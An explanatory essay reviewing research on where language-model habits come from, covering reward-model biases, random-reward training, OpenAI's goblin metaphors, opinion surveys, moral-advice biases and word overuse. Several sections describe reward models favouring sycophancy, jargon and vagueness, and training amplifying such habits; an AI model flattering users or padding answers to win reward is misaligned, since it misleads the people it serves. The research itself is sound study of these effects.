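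Still, the human part is easy to identify, because real people could sincerely make every comparison in the table and only the method of adding them up comes from elsewhere. But raters might not answer sincerely. Under a Borda count, voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, for example by ranking a strong rival to their favorite lower than they honestly would. Raters who understood this could produce labels that record preferences nobody holds.

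### When the reward model learns the wrong reason

Even when raters agree with one another, a reward model trained on their preferences can also rank responses differently than they do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models with people on five superficial features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. It uses "sycophancy" for flattery and effusive agreement, whether or not the user's belief is false.

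To isolate each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add it, for instance by turning plain advice about exercise into medical jargon. They then had the model rewrite that version to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Because both versions had been rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should cancel out. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data, scored the same pairs.

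The reward models ranked 39.4% of pairs differently from the human majority. The rankings differed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, where the models favoured the added feature far more often than people did. On list formatting, where both the models and people strongly favoured lists, the rankings differed only about 15% of the time.

The reward models and the human judges picked the flattering answer at similar overall rates, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The similar rates therefore don't show that the models had learned when people prefer flattery. The researchers acknowledge that three votes per pair make a noisy standard, so some of the disagreement may come from the human judgments.

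The researchers then looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper treats these choices as human, but the training data combines several existing datasets, and some of the labels could have come from a model.

When a reward model seems to exaggerate a real leaning, part of the apparent exaggeration comes from how the test counts. A 54.4% preference for jargon translates into a score gap of only 0.18, but the test records which answer scores higher and ignores the margin. A reward model that had learned exactly this leaning would therefore pick the jargon in every pair where nothing else differed. It would look strongly biased toward jargon even though it represented the labels perfectly. Whether users notice the leaning depends on β.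 At β = 10, the gap takes an indifferent model from 50% jargon to 85%.

The more serious problem is that the raters behind those labels may not have liked jargon. In ordinary data, answers full of technical terms often also show more expertise, and raters may have chosen them for that. When the researchers separated the jargon from the content, people wanted it much less than the training data implied. The reward model had learned to reward a feature that accompanied what people valued. If asked, those raters might well have said they didn't want more jargon, which would make the tendency optimization-generated. People still preferred lists after the same separation, so an assistant that writes too many lists has probably learned a preference that people have. One weakness of this comparison is that the people who judged the controlled pairs were not the ones who labelled the training data,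 and the two groups may have different tastes.

The results of the fix are consistent with this explanation. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting that answer. After this, jargon no longer went along with quality. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and the average fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

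The same repair increased disagreement for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the repair, the reward models' preference for lists matched people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker, so training them to score both lower moved them further from human preferences. A developer who wants less flattery than people choose might still be happy with that result, but that would be a policy decision, and it would be misleading to call it a correction of the reward model's mistakes.

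### Rewards that contain no preference

Even a reward model's errors are connected to something people did. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that connection by training language models to solve mathematics problems and rewarding their answers at random.

The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Normally a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Here, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward regardless of its content. Correct and incorrect answers therefore get the same average reward, so under the reweighting formula, training should not change the model.

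Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, initially solved 49.4% of the problems on the standard MATH-500 test. Its score rose by 21.4 percentage points after training with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards only for particular wrong answers, and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little with random rewards or got worse.

The training made an existing habit of the Qwen model more frequent. Beforehand, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output, and it was right far more often when it did so. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions containing code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues skipped the training and made the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python, its accuracy rose by 15 points.

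Shao and colleagues attribute the change to a limit in GRPO called clipping, which stops one update from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points in one update, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but on this account clipping restricts the rise of rare tokens more, so the model's common habits gradually grow stronger. In their main runs, accuracy and the use of code rose with clipping but not without it. Other runs without clipping got better or worse by chance.

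Later researchers have disputed almost every part of this. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in the Qwen model, and calculated that its influence was far too small to guide learning. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also report gains from random rewards in two models outside the Qwen-Math family, one of them a Llama model trained on another model's reasoning. They propose that stronger models benefit more because random rewards do less harm when most answers in a group are right.

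Another explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) again found gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on Llama, and concluded that training had mostly helped the Qwen model recall memorized problems. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The original experiments also hint at memorization. On a 2025 competition whose problems were too recent for any of the models to have seen, the rewards that ignored correctness changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

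The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers of this kind with official or standardized results for the same models, and listed *Spurious Rewards* first among the discrepancies. They argue that training should at least raise scores more than a better prompt does. The sentence about Python added 15 points, so a prompt might account for about that much of the 21.4-point gain.

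Memorization can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw gains on arithmetic problems that they had generated themselves. They trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more carefully chosen mix of text. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The difference between the two versions must therefore come from what each had already learned.

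Mao and colleagues also highlight the best of their 16 runs, in which the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. The rewards contain no information about which answers are right, but picking out the best run afterwards requires checking the answers. So the average gain of 4.5 points is a better guide to what random rewards do without that selection.

In a further experiment, they replaced the problems with meaningless strings of tokens. When the prompt also contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When it contained only the meaningless tokens, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction seems to have led the model to use its mathematical habits, which the random updates could strengthen in some runs.

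The findings for Llama are also less uniform than they first appeared. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that such rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but on none of the other tasks. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The researchers mostly agree that the result depends on what the model had learned before this training.

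That agreement is enough to show that a model's behaviour can shift a long way even when the reward doesn't favour the new behaviour, which partly answers the question about raters. The Qwen model presumably learned to write Python from its pretraining text, so optimization amplified an existing habit whose content came from the people who wrote that text.

These experiments all involve mathematics or logic, and none measured opinions or sycophancy. But preference data has a rough equivalent of the random reward, because when raters don't care about a feature of an answer, their labels are nearly random with respect to it. If random rewards can strengthen a common habit, training could make an assistant use its common phrases even more often although raters are indifferent to them, but nobody has yet shown that this happens.

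### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

OpenAI's models developed an odd habit of filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why, though the habit's history is only partly documented. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4.

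The investigators found a clue in the feature that lets users choose the assistant's personality. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, which is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in ChatGPT's other responses. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of the whimsy, but they don't seem to have asked for goblins.

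OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as the creatures became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions.

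The published account doesn't identify what produced the reward for goblins, so it doesn't show that raters found them charming. If people compared the answers and liked the creatures, their preference selected the habit, at least within the Nerdy style. If a model graded the answers against a description of the style, it may have treated goblins as a sign of playfulness, much as the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* rewarded jargon. OpenAI employees chose to have a nerdy personality and presumably wrote its instructions, but that doesn't mean they preferred goblins.

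The spread beyond the Nerdy personality is easier to classify. The company applied the reward to only that style, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted creatures in ordinary answers. Creatures became more common there because of how training generalized, so the habit was optimization-generated in ordinary answers even if raters loved it in Nerdy ones.

OpenAI also describes how such a habit can sustain itself. The reward makes a verbal tic more common, the developer reuses some of the model's outputs as demonstrations, and the next round of training teaches the tic again by imitation. The company searched the demonstrations for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

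OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. For its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them.

The reused outputs probably contributed to this, but OpenAI didn't report training a second GPT-5.5 without them. It also doesn't say whether the old reward was still in use during the model's early training, which would be another explanation. If the demonstrations were responsible, GPT-5.5 picked up the habit by copying examples and didn't need a reward that favoured goblins. A researcher who examined that model alone could trace the goblins to its demonstrations without learning that a reward in an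 earlier model's training had put them there.

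## Which humans, and which test, set the baseline?

Goblins are an easy case because hardly anyone fills their metaphors with them, so the habit looks odd compared with any group's writing. Most tendencies look ordinary compared with one group and strange compared with another. Suppose that 10% of web authors who mention the brain myth accept it, 40% of raters prefer an answer that accepts it, and 65% of the public believe it. An assistant that accepts the myth 40% of the time makes the mistake four times as often as the web authors, matches the raters, and is wrong less often than the public.

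The groups also did different tasks. The authors wrote, while the raters judged what a model had written, and a person can prefer to read something they would never write. The public answered a question about their beliefs.

### Opinions before and after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used the American public as their baseline. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their alignment score falls the further a model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, a model that always answers one step lower scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

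The base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback came closest to people who were liberal, well educated and well off. The table shows the scores of one base model and one later model trained on human feedback.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
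| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The later model is further from all four groups. It ranks closest to liberals and the well off because its scores for them fell least. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, while no large group of people is that uniform in its opinions. Over 99% of its answers approved of Joe Biden, for example. They describe this as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

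Exaggeration alone can change which group a model seems to resemble. Suppose group X splits 55–45 on a two-option question, group Y splits 90–10 the same way, and a base model splits 52–48. The base model scores 0.97 against X and 0.62 against Y. If training only strengthens the model's existing preference to 99–1, the scores become 0.56 and 0.91, so the closest group changes from X to Y even though the model still favours the same option. The base model's closeness to X may mean very little, since a coin flip would score 0.95 against X. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found something similar in real surveys. Once they randomized the order of the options, models' answers came close to uniform, and the models seemed to best represent whichever groups had the most evenly spread opinions.

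The groups closest to OpenAI's later models resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had a college degree. The raters may explain the shift toward these groups, but Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial systems. AI21's model trained on human feedback kept roughly the profile of the base models, so human feedback does not always produce this shift. All nine models represented people over 65 poorly. InstructGPT had almost no raters of that age, but the base models had the same gap, so the raters can't be the only cause.

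In 2023, it was unclear whether multiple-choice results carry over to conversation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that its 21 models were just as narrow when they answered freely, but it did not compare stages of training. Bladon and Bent did compare them, and their results for Qwen and China suggest that opinions still shift a long way after pretraining.

### Moral advice

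Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, also compared models with the American public. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that they gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 people and four assistants: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. The assistants were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, they were also more inclined to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

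This is omission bias, which people also have. Further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, found it again in the assistants, including on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The assistants also showed a yes–no bias, leaning towards "no" even when a rewording had reversed what "no" meant, so the wording of a question could reverse their advice. The human participants did not do this, which Cheung told 404 Media made the result surprising. With the public as the baseline, the omission bias is a stronger version of a human bias and the yes–no bias is new.

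To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases. The base model had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on about 10 million of people's answers in psychology experiments. In the abstract of their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung and colleagues concluded that the biases "likely arise" from chatbot training. In the published abstract, they claim only "some evidence" for this, which is about as much as a comparison within one model family can support.

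The raters would be a different baseline, but nobody has tested them on these dilemmas. A rater might prefer cautious advice from a machine yet be willing to act in the same situation. Raters also couldn't have rewarded or punished the inconsistency, because each preference label concerns only one prompt. If one rater prefers "no" as the answer to "Should I report my colleague?" and another prefers "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", both labels are reasonable, but a model that learns from both can contradict itself in a way neither rater would endorse.

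In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize the earlier work for using only 13 paired dilemmas, and present a set of 218. Each dilemma has two versions with the same possible outcomes. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's permission. In the second, the friend will do it unless the driver objects. A model that advises giving permission in the first version and not objecting in the second consistently favours ending the deer's suffering. A model that recommends doing nothing in both gives contradictory advice, and the share of pairs where this happens is its omission bias rate.

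Across eight finished models, the rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. The gap was widest in Llama 3.1, at 49.1% for the small model and 11.0% for the large one. If chatbot training causes omission bias, its effect evidently depends heavily on the model being trained, although Lee and colleagues note that the small and large models may also have been trained differently.

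These percentages can't show whether models are worse than people, because OMIT has no human sample and uses consistency as its baseline. The researchers also deliberately chose difficult scenarios. They had a model answer 657 candidate scenarios in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept those where at least two of the roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The average rate was about 30% on the chosen scenarios and 17% on a random sample of the candidates.

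OMIT also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues reported, because answering "no" always means doing nothing. A model that answered "no" to every question would have an omission bias rate of 100%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest rate, answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7% of pairs, so it was often inconsistent in the other direction.

### Is "no" a judgment or a word?

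A yes–no bias could be a reluctance to approve of things or a habit of producing a particular word. Only a reluctance would be comparable to people's moral attitudes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' moral choices, and concluded that earlier findings about those choices did not hold.

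Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, which researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for it in five models and found the reverse, a lean towards "no" whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers on the "no" side by 31% to 203%.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes in ten recent models, using 20 dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Huang also varied which answer came first and, in other trials, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. A bias tied to the word itself should disappear with the neutral labels, while a preference for rejecting proposals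 should remain.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position on the page. With neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting. GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, would have passed an ordinary yes–no test because its apparent bias was close to zero (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict.

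The result for Sonnet 4.5 changes what needs explaining. If a model just tends to write "no", it doesn't matter whether web authors or raters are more morally timid than the public. When Huang let the models state a decision in their own words and had another model record it, the outcomes agreed closely with separate numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (the median correlation was 0.87). So the models had fairly stable positions that the yes-no format distorted. It is unclear how much of the bias Cheung and colleagues found came from the answer format, since Huang studied later models.

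### Words that few people write and readers may prefer

After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" became much more common in scientific abstracts. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words whose use jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and which ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more often than human authors when it wrote abstracts for the same papers.

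The words were also much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's output, so the model was probably not copying their frequency from its training text. A popular theory was that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own dialect of English. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of regional varieties of English and found no sign that any of them favoured these words, though the collection had only about a million words of each variety.

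They then measured how unpredictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2. For the base model, the two kinds were about equally unpredictable (1.62 and 1.63 on their measure). For the chat version, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable than the human ones (0.89 against 1.05). Something in post-training had therefore moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, although the measure covers the style as a whole and can't isolate the 21 words.

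If raters caused the overuse of words like "delve", readers should prefer abstracts that contain them. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. The readers slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.174). When an abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, about 58% chose the other version. In the remaining pairs, readers very slightly preferred the abstracts with the overused words, but this could also have been chance. The test was also biased against these words, because ChatGPT had to include them whether or not they fitted.

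Juzek and Ward (2025) tried again with a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model and had both write the rest. The Instruct version used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model and "underscore" about 29 times as often. The first figure is uncertain because the base model wrote "nuanced" only about once in 2.3 million words. The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more frequent in its text than in the real second halves.

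For the new reader experiment, the Instruct model wrote hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, this time with no requirement that they include the flagged words. The researchers paired abstracts containing many of those words with abstracts containing few. They recruited 400 people from English-using countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and excluded 46.8% of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining readers chose the abstract with more of the flagged words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically reliable preference.

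So the people who wrote the abstracts don't tend to use these words, but people like those who might have rated them slightly prefer them. The habit of using them is a distortion compared with how the writers write, but compared with what these readers like, it is a preference that training picked up and exaggerated.

The exaggeration would have to be very large, though. A 52.4–47.6 split corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. Even if a single word accounted for the whole gap, the reweighting formula would make it only about 2.6 times as common at β = 10, and an 84-fold rise would need a β of about 46. Other causes probably contributed. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the Instruct model also learned from demonstrations but doubt that this affects vocabulary. In stage-by-stage measurements of OLMo-2 and Zephyr, however, most of the change in style came from demonstrations, which gives some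 reason to think they may affect vocabulary too.

"Delve" is the most famous example but has the least support. The second experiment excluded abstracts containing it and other notorious words because readers had turned against them. Readers seem to have resisted "nuanced" too, choosing the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and want more data. Nobody can now repeat the original judgments with readers who have never heard of ChatGPT, and if today's readers avoid words they associate with chatbots, they are a poor substitute for raters who worked before anyone had made that association.

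### Why a base model's score of zero is hard to interpret

The claim that chatbot training gave Llama its moral biases depends on the base model having none. But base models often continue a question instead of answering it. A base model that writes "yes" and "no" equally often, whatever the question, has a yes–no bias of zero, just as a perfectly consistent adviser would.

The same random answers would look biased on a different test, OMIT. A model that answered by coin flip would choose inaction in both versions 25% of the time, more than twice the rate of the large Llama 3.1 assistant. If post-training had only taught the model to answer questions, a researcher might still conclude from the yes–no measure that it had introduced a bias, or from OMIT that it had removed one.

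The scoring can hide how rarely a base model answers the question. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, ignored every other continuation, and rescaled the letters to total 100%. Suppose a base model gives A 0.6%, B 0.4%, and everything else 99%. After rescaling, its answers appear to split 60–40, although it would have produced one of those letters only 1% of the time.

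A more subtle difficulty arises if the base model does answer, but only loosely in line with any position. Huang describes a model's choices with this rule:

P(endorses the action) = 1 / (1 + e^−((θ ± m) / s))

Here θ is the model's position on the dilemma, taken from numerical ratings, and m is how far the wording shifts that position. The reversed wording shifts it equally far the other way. How loosely the answers follow the position is s, so a small s means decisive answers. For an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) with m = 0.3, the two wordings produce answers 16 percentage points apart at s = 0.95, the least decisive value Huang found. With the same m, the answers are 91 points apart at s = 0.1.

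Huang tested only finished models, but the same arithmetic applies to a base model and the assistant trained from it. If post-training makes answers more decisive without changing m, a bias that was nearly invisible in the base model will seem to come from the training. Decisiveness can also hide a bias. When the model has a strong position on a dilemma (θ = 0.8), the gap at s = 0.1 is less than one point, because both wordings produce nearly the same answer every time. Huang judged one of the models with near-zero scores to be genuinely robust. In another, strong positions and two opposing pushes had hidden the bias, and a third was too decisive for the data to show whether it was robust.

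For a fair comparison, researchers therefore have to show that the base model can do the test at all. They can report how much of its output counts as an answer and include questions in the same format that have an obvious answer. They can also check whether its ratings agree across different scales and wordings, as Huang did for finished models. If they don't agree, there is no stable position to compare with the assistant's. In the study by Cheung and colleagues, Centaur partly meets this standard because it learned to respond in the format of psychology experiments during training. But it learned by imitating people, so its lack of bias may reflect those people more than the base model underneath.

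Another solution is to choose a task that suits both models. Finishing a half-written abstract is close to what a base model does in pretraining, and the Instruct version can do it too. This makes the vocabulary comparison by Juzek and Ward easier to trust than most questionnaires. The same approach could work for sycophancy. Each model would get a transcript in which one person tells another that they want to use the idle 90 per cent of their brain, and would write the other person's reply. But the base model would be predicting what some person says next, while the Instruct version might treat the request as fiction, so researchers would still have to show that both sets of replies measured the same behaviour.

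### When the prompts don't match the training text

Comparing a model directly with its training data avoids having to test a base model, but the two can still be mismatched. The usual measure comes from a 2017 paper on image recognition by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. For each activity, *Men Also Like Shopping* compared the share of women in the training images with the share in the model's predictions. Women made up about 67% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in the predictions. The paper called such an increase bias amplification.

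*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) applied the same idea to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The model seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance of occupations considerably. But the captions in its training data often stated a person's gender, while the researchers' prompts named only the occupation. Once the researchers accounted for such differences, most of the amplification disappeared.

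Suppose, for example, that 100 training images show engineers. Thirty are captioned "female engineer". The other 70 are captioned only "engineer" and show 63 men and 7 women. Women make up 37% of all the engineers but 10% of those whose caption doesn't mention gender. If 10% of the images generated for the prompt "engineer" show women, the model has reproduced the proportion in the training images with that caption, but it seems to make the imbalance much worse when the baseline is all 100 images.

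The brain question carries the same risk. The user in the example took the 90 per cent claim for granted and asked for help, so the relevant human text is what people write back to someone who does that. If most of those replies offer brain exercises, an assistant that offers them too may have inherited the habit in full. But many web pages that mention the claim exist to debunk it, and a model that accepted the myth more often than those pages do would seem to have acquired the habit later.

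## What have experiments that swap base models or training data found?

Researchers can avoid many of these mismatches by comparing finished assistants with one another, without testing the base models. If two assistants differ in only one respect, such as the base model or the dataset, any difference in their answers to the same prompts comes from that or from chance.

A crossed design examines two ingredients at once. A researcher takes two base models and two post-training datasets and trains all four combinations. Suppose the four assistants accept the brain myth at these rates:

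| | Dataset X | Dataset Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 20% | 25% |
| Base model B | 60% | 65% |

Changing the base model moves the rate by 40 points and changing the dataset moves it by 5, so the results group by base model. They would group by dataset if both models accepted the myth about 20% of the time after training on X and about 60% after training on Y. If only model B trained on Y accepted the myth often, the tendency would depend on both the base model and the dataset.

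### Thirty-two cognitive biases in twelve models

Itzhak and colleagues used this design and concluded that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets. Tulu-2 is a curated set of conversations between users and assistants, and Flan presents more than 1,000 language-processing tasks as instructions with answers. The original developers had trained OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan, so the swap gave each model the other's data. The researchers trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

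They then scored all twelve models on 32 biases, from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the bias people typically show. The table gives scores for four of these biases, averaged over the three seeds. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the score here is for valid arguments.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
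|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Framing effect | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Status quo bias | −0.23 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.19 |

Models that share a base model score similarly on belief bias and the framing effect. Loss aversion scores group by dataset instead, although one bias out of 32 could do so by chance. Status quo bias scores group by neither, and their averages hide a lot of noise. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 differed only in seed, but scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27.

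To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. They then used silhouette scores to measure how well different groupings separated the models. A model's silhouette score is its average distance to the other group minus its average distance to its own group, divided by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing. Only grouping by base model did clearly better than chance, scoring 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by dataset and an average of 0.014 for random groupings.

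The base models did not necessarily show these biases themselves. On belief bias, OLMo's base model scored 0.04 and its developers' finished version scored −0.32, while the corresponding scores for T5 were −0.03 and +0.50. Itzhak and colleagues therefore distinguish latent bias, an internal pattern acquired in pretraining, from observed bias, the form that pattern takes in a model's answers. On this account, T5 already had a tendency towards belief bias, and fine-tuning on either dataset brought it out. Such a tendency is neither inherited nor amplified in the usual sense, because the base model did not measurably show it.

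Latent bias remains a hypothesis, because the researchers inferred it from the finished models' answers and did not look for it inside the base models. They also assumed, without testing, that random seeds affect only observed bias. The base models' near-zero scores may mean little, because those models could barely answer multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, OLMo's base model scored 28.6% and T5's scored 23.0%.

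### How strong is the case for pretraining?

A silhouette score of 0.104 is low. It means that models with different base models were, on average, only about 12% further apart than models with the same one. When Itzhak and colleagues compared 6,000 scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, the base model's lead shrank. Grouping by base model scored 0.066 and grouping by dataset scored 0.034. Both beat chance, so the dataset also had a detectable effect, though a smaller one than the base model.

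"Pretraining" here also includes differences other than the training text. T5 and OLMo differ in size and architecture, and T5 learned mainly by filling gaps in passages, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could have produced the grouping. A second comparison partly addresses this problem by using Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike. Itzhak and colleagues tested six versions of these models that other groups had trained on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, and the base model again explained more than the dataset did (0.096 against 0.014). But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split by base model would happen by chance one time in ten.

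The researchers also saved computation in the main experiment by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Across the biases, their models' scores correlated only loosely with those of the originals, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. OLMo scored far higher than T5 on the framing effect in the table, but among the original finished models T5 scored higher, at 0.44 against OLMo's 0.35. At least one of the clearest base-model effects may therefore depend on how the researchers trained their copies.

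This experiment did not involve preference labels either. Tulu-2 and Flan contain demonstrations, so the results compare pretraining with imitation and do not show how much raters contribute. The data also isn't purely human, since ShareGPT, for example, consists of conversations people had with ChatGPT.

A swap measures only the difference between the alternatives the researcher chose. If Tulu-2 and Flan contain equally little about anchoring, swapping them will not change the bias much, even if a third dataset could eliminate anchoring. A fairer test of how much training data matters would use datasets whose examples conflict on the behaviour being tested.

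### When the datasets disagree

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained Llama, Qwen and OLMo base models on datasets built to contrast as much as possible. They took Pew survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They then made eleven versions of the training data, varying the share of examples that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100%.

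For Llama, training on demonstrations alone raised the share of matching answers that agreed with Democrats rather than Republicans from 0% to 99%. How much the models exaggerated an imbalance in the data depended more on the training method than on the base model. On questions the data covered, every method made the models' answers more one-sided than the data. Even training on demonstrations did this, though it should ideally reproduce the data's proportions, so at least some of the exaggeration came from the training process.

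The effect was weaker on questions the data did not cover. The models' preferences still moved towards the data, but the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples. This difference in coverage may explain why these results differ from those of Itzhak and colleagues. The survey data contained the answers that the researchers later tested, while ordinary instruction data rarely includes examples of how to respond to an irrelevant number such as 74%. Later training may override the base model's influence only on behaviour that the later data covers.

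A model can keep a bias from earlier training data even after training on later data. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that already favoured one party and trained them again on a balanced mixture. A second round of training on demonstrations could remove the preference, but direct preference optimization with the same mixture left most of it intact. A strongly partisan model became balanced only when a clear majority of the new data favoured the other party.

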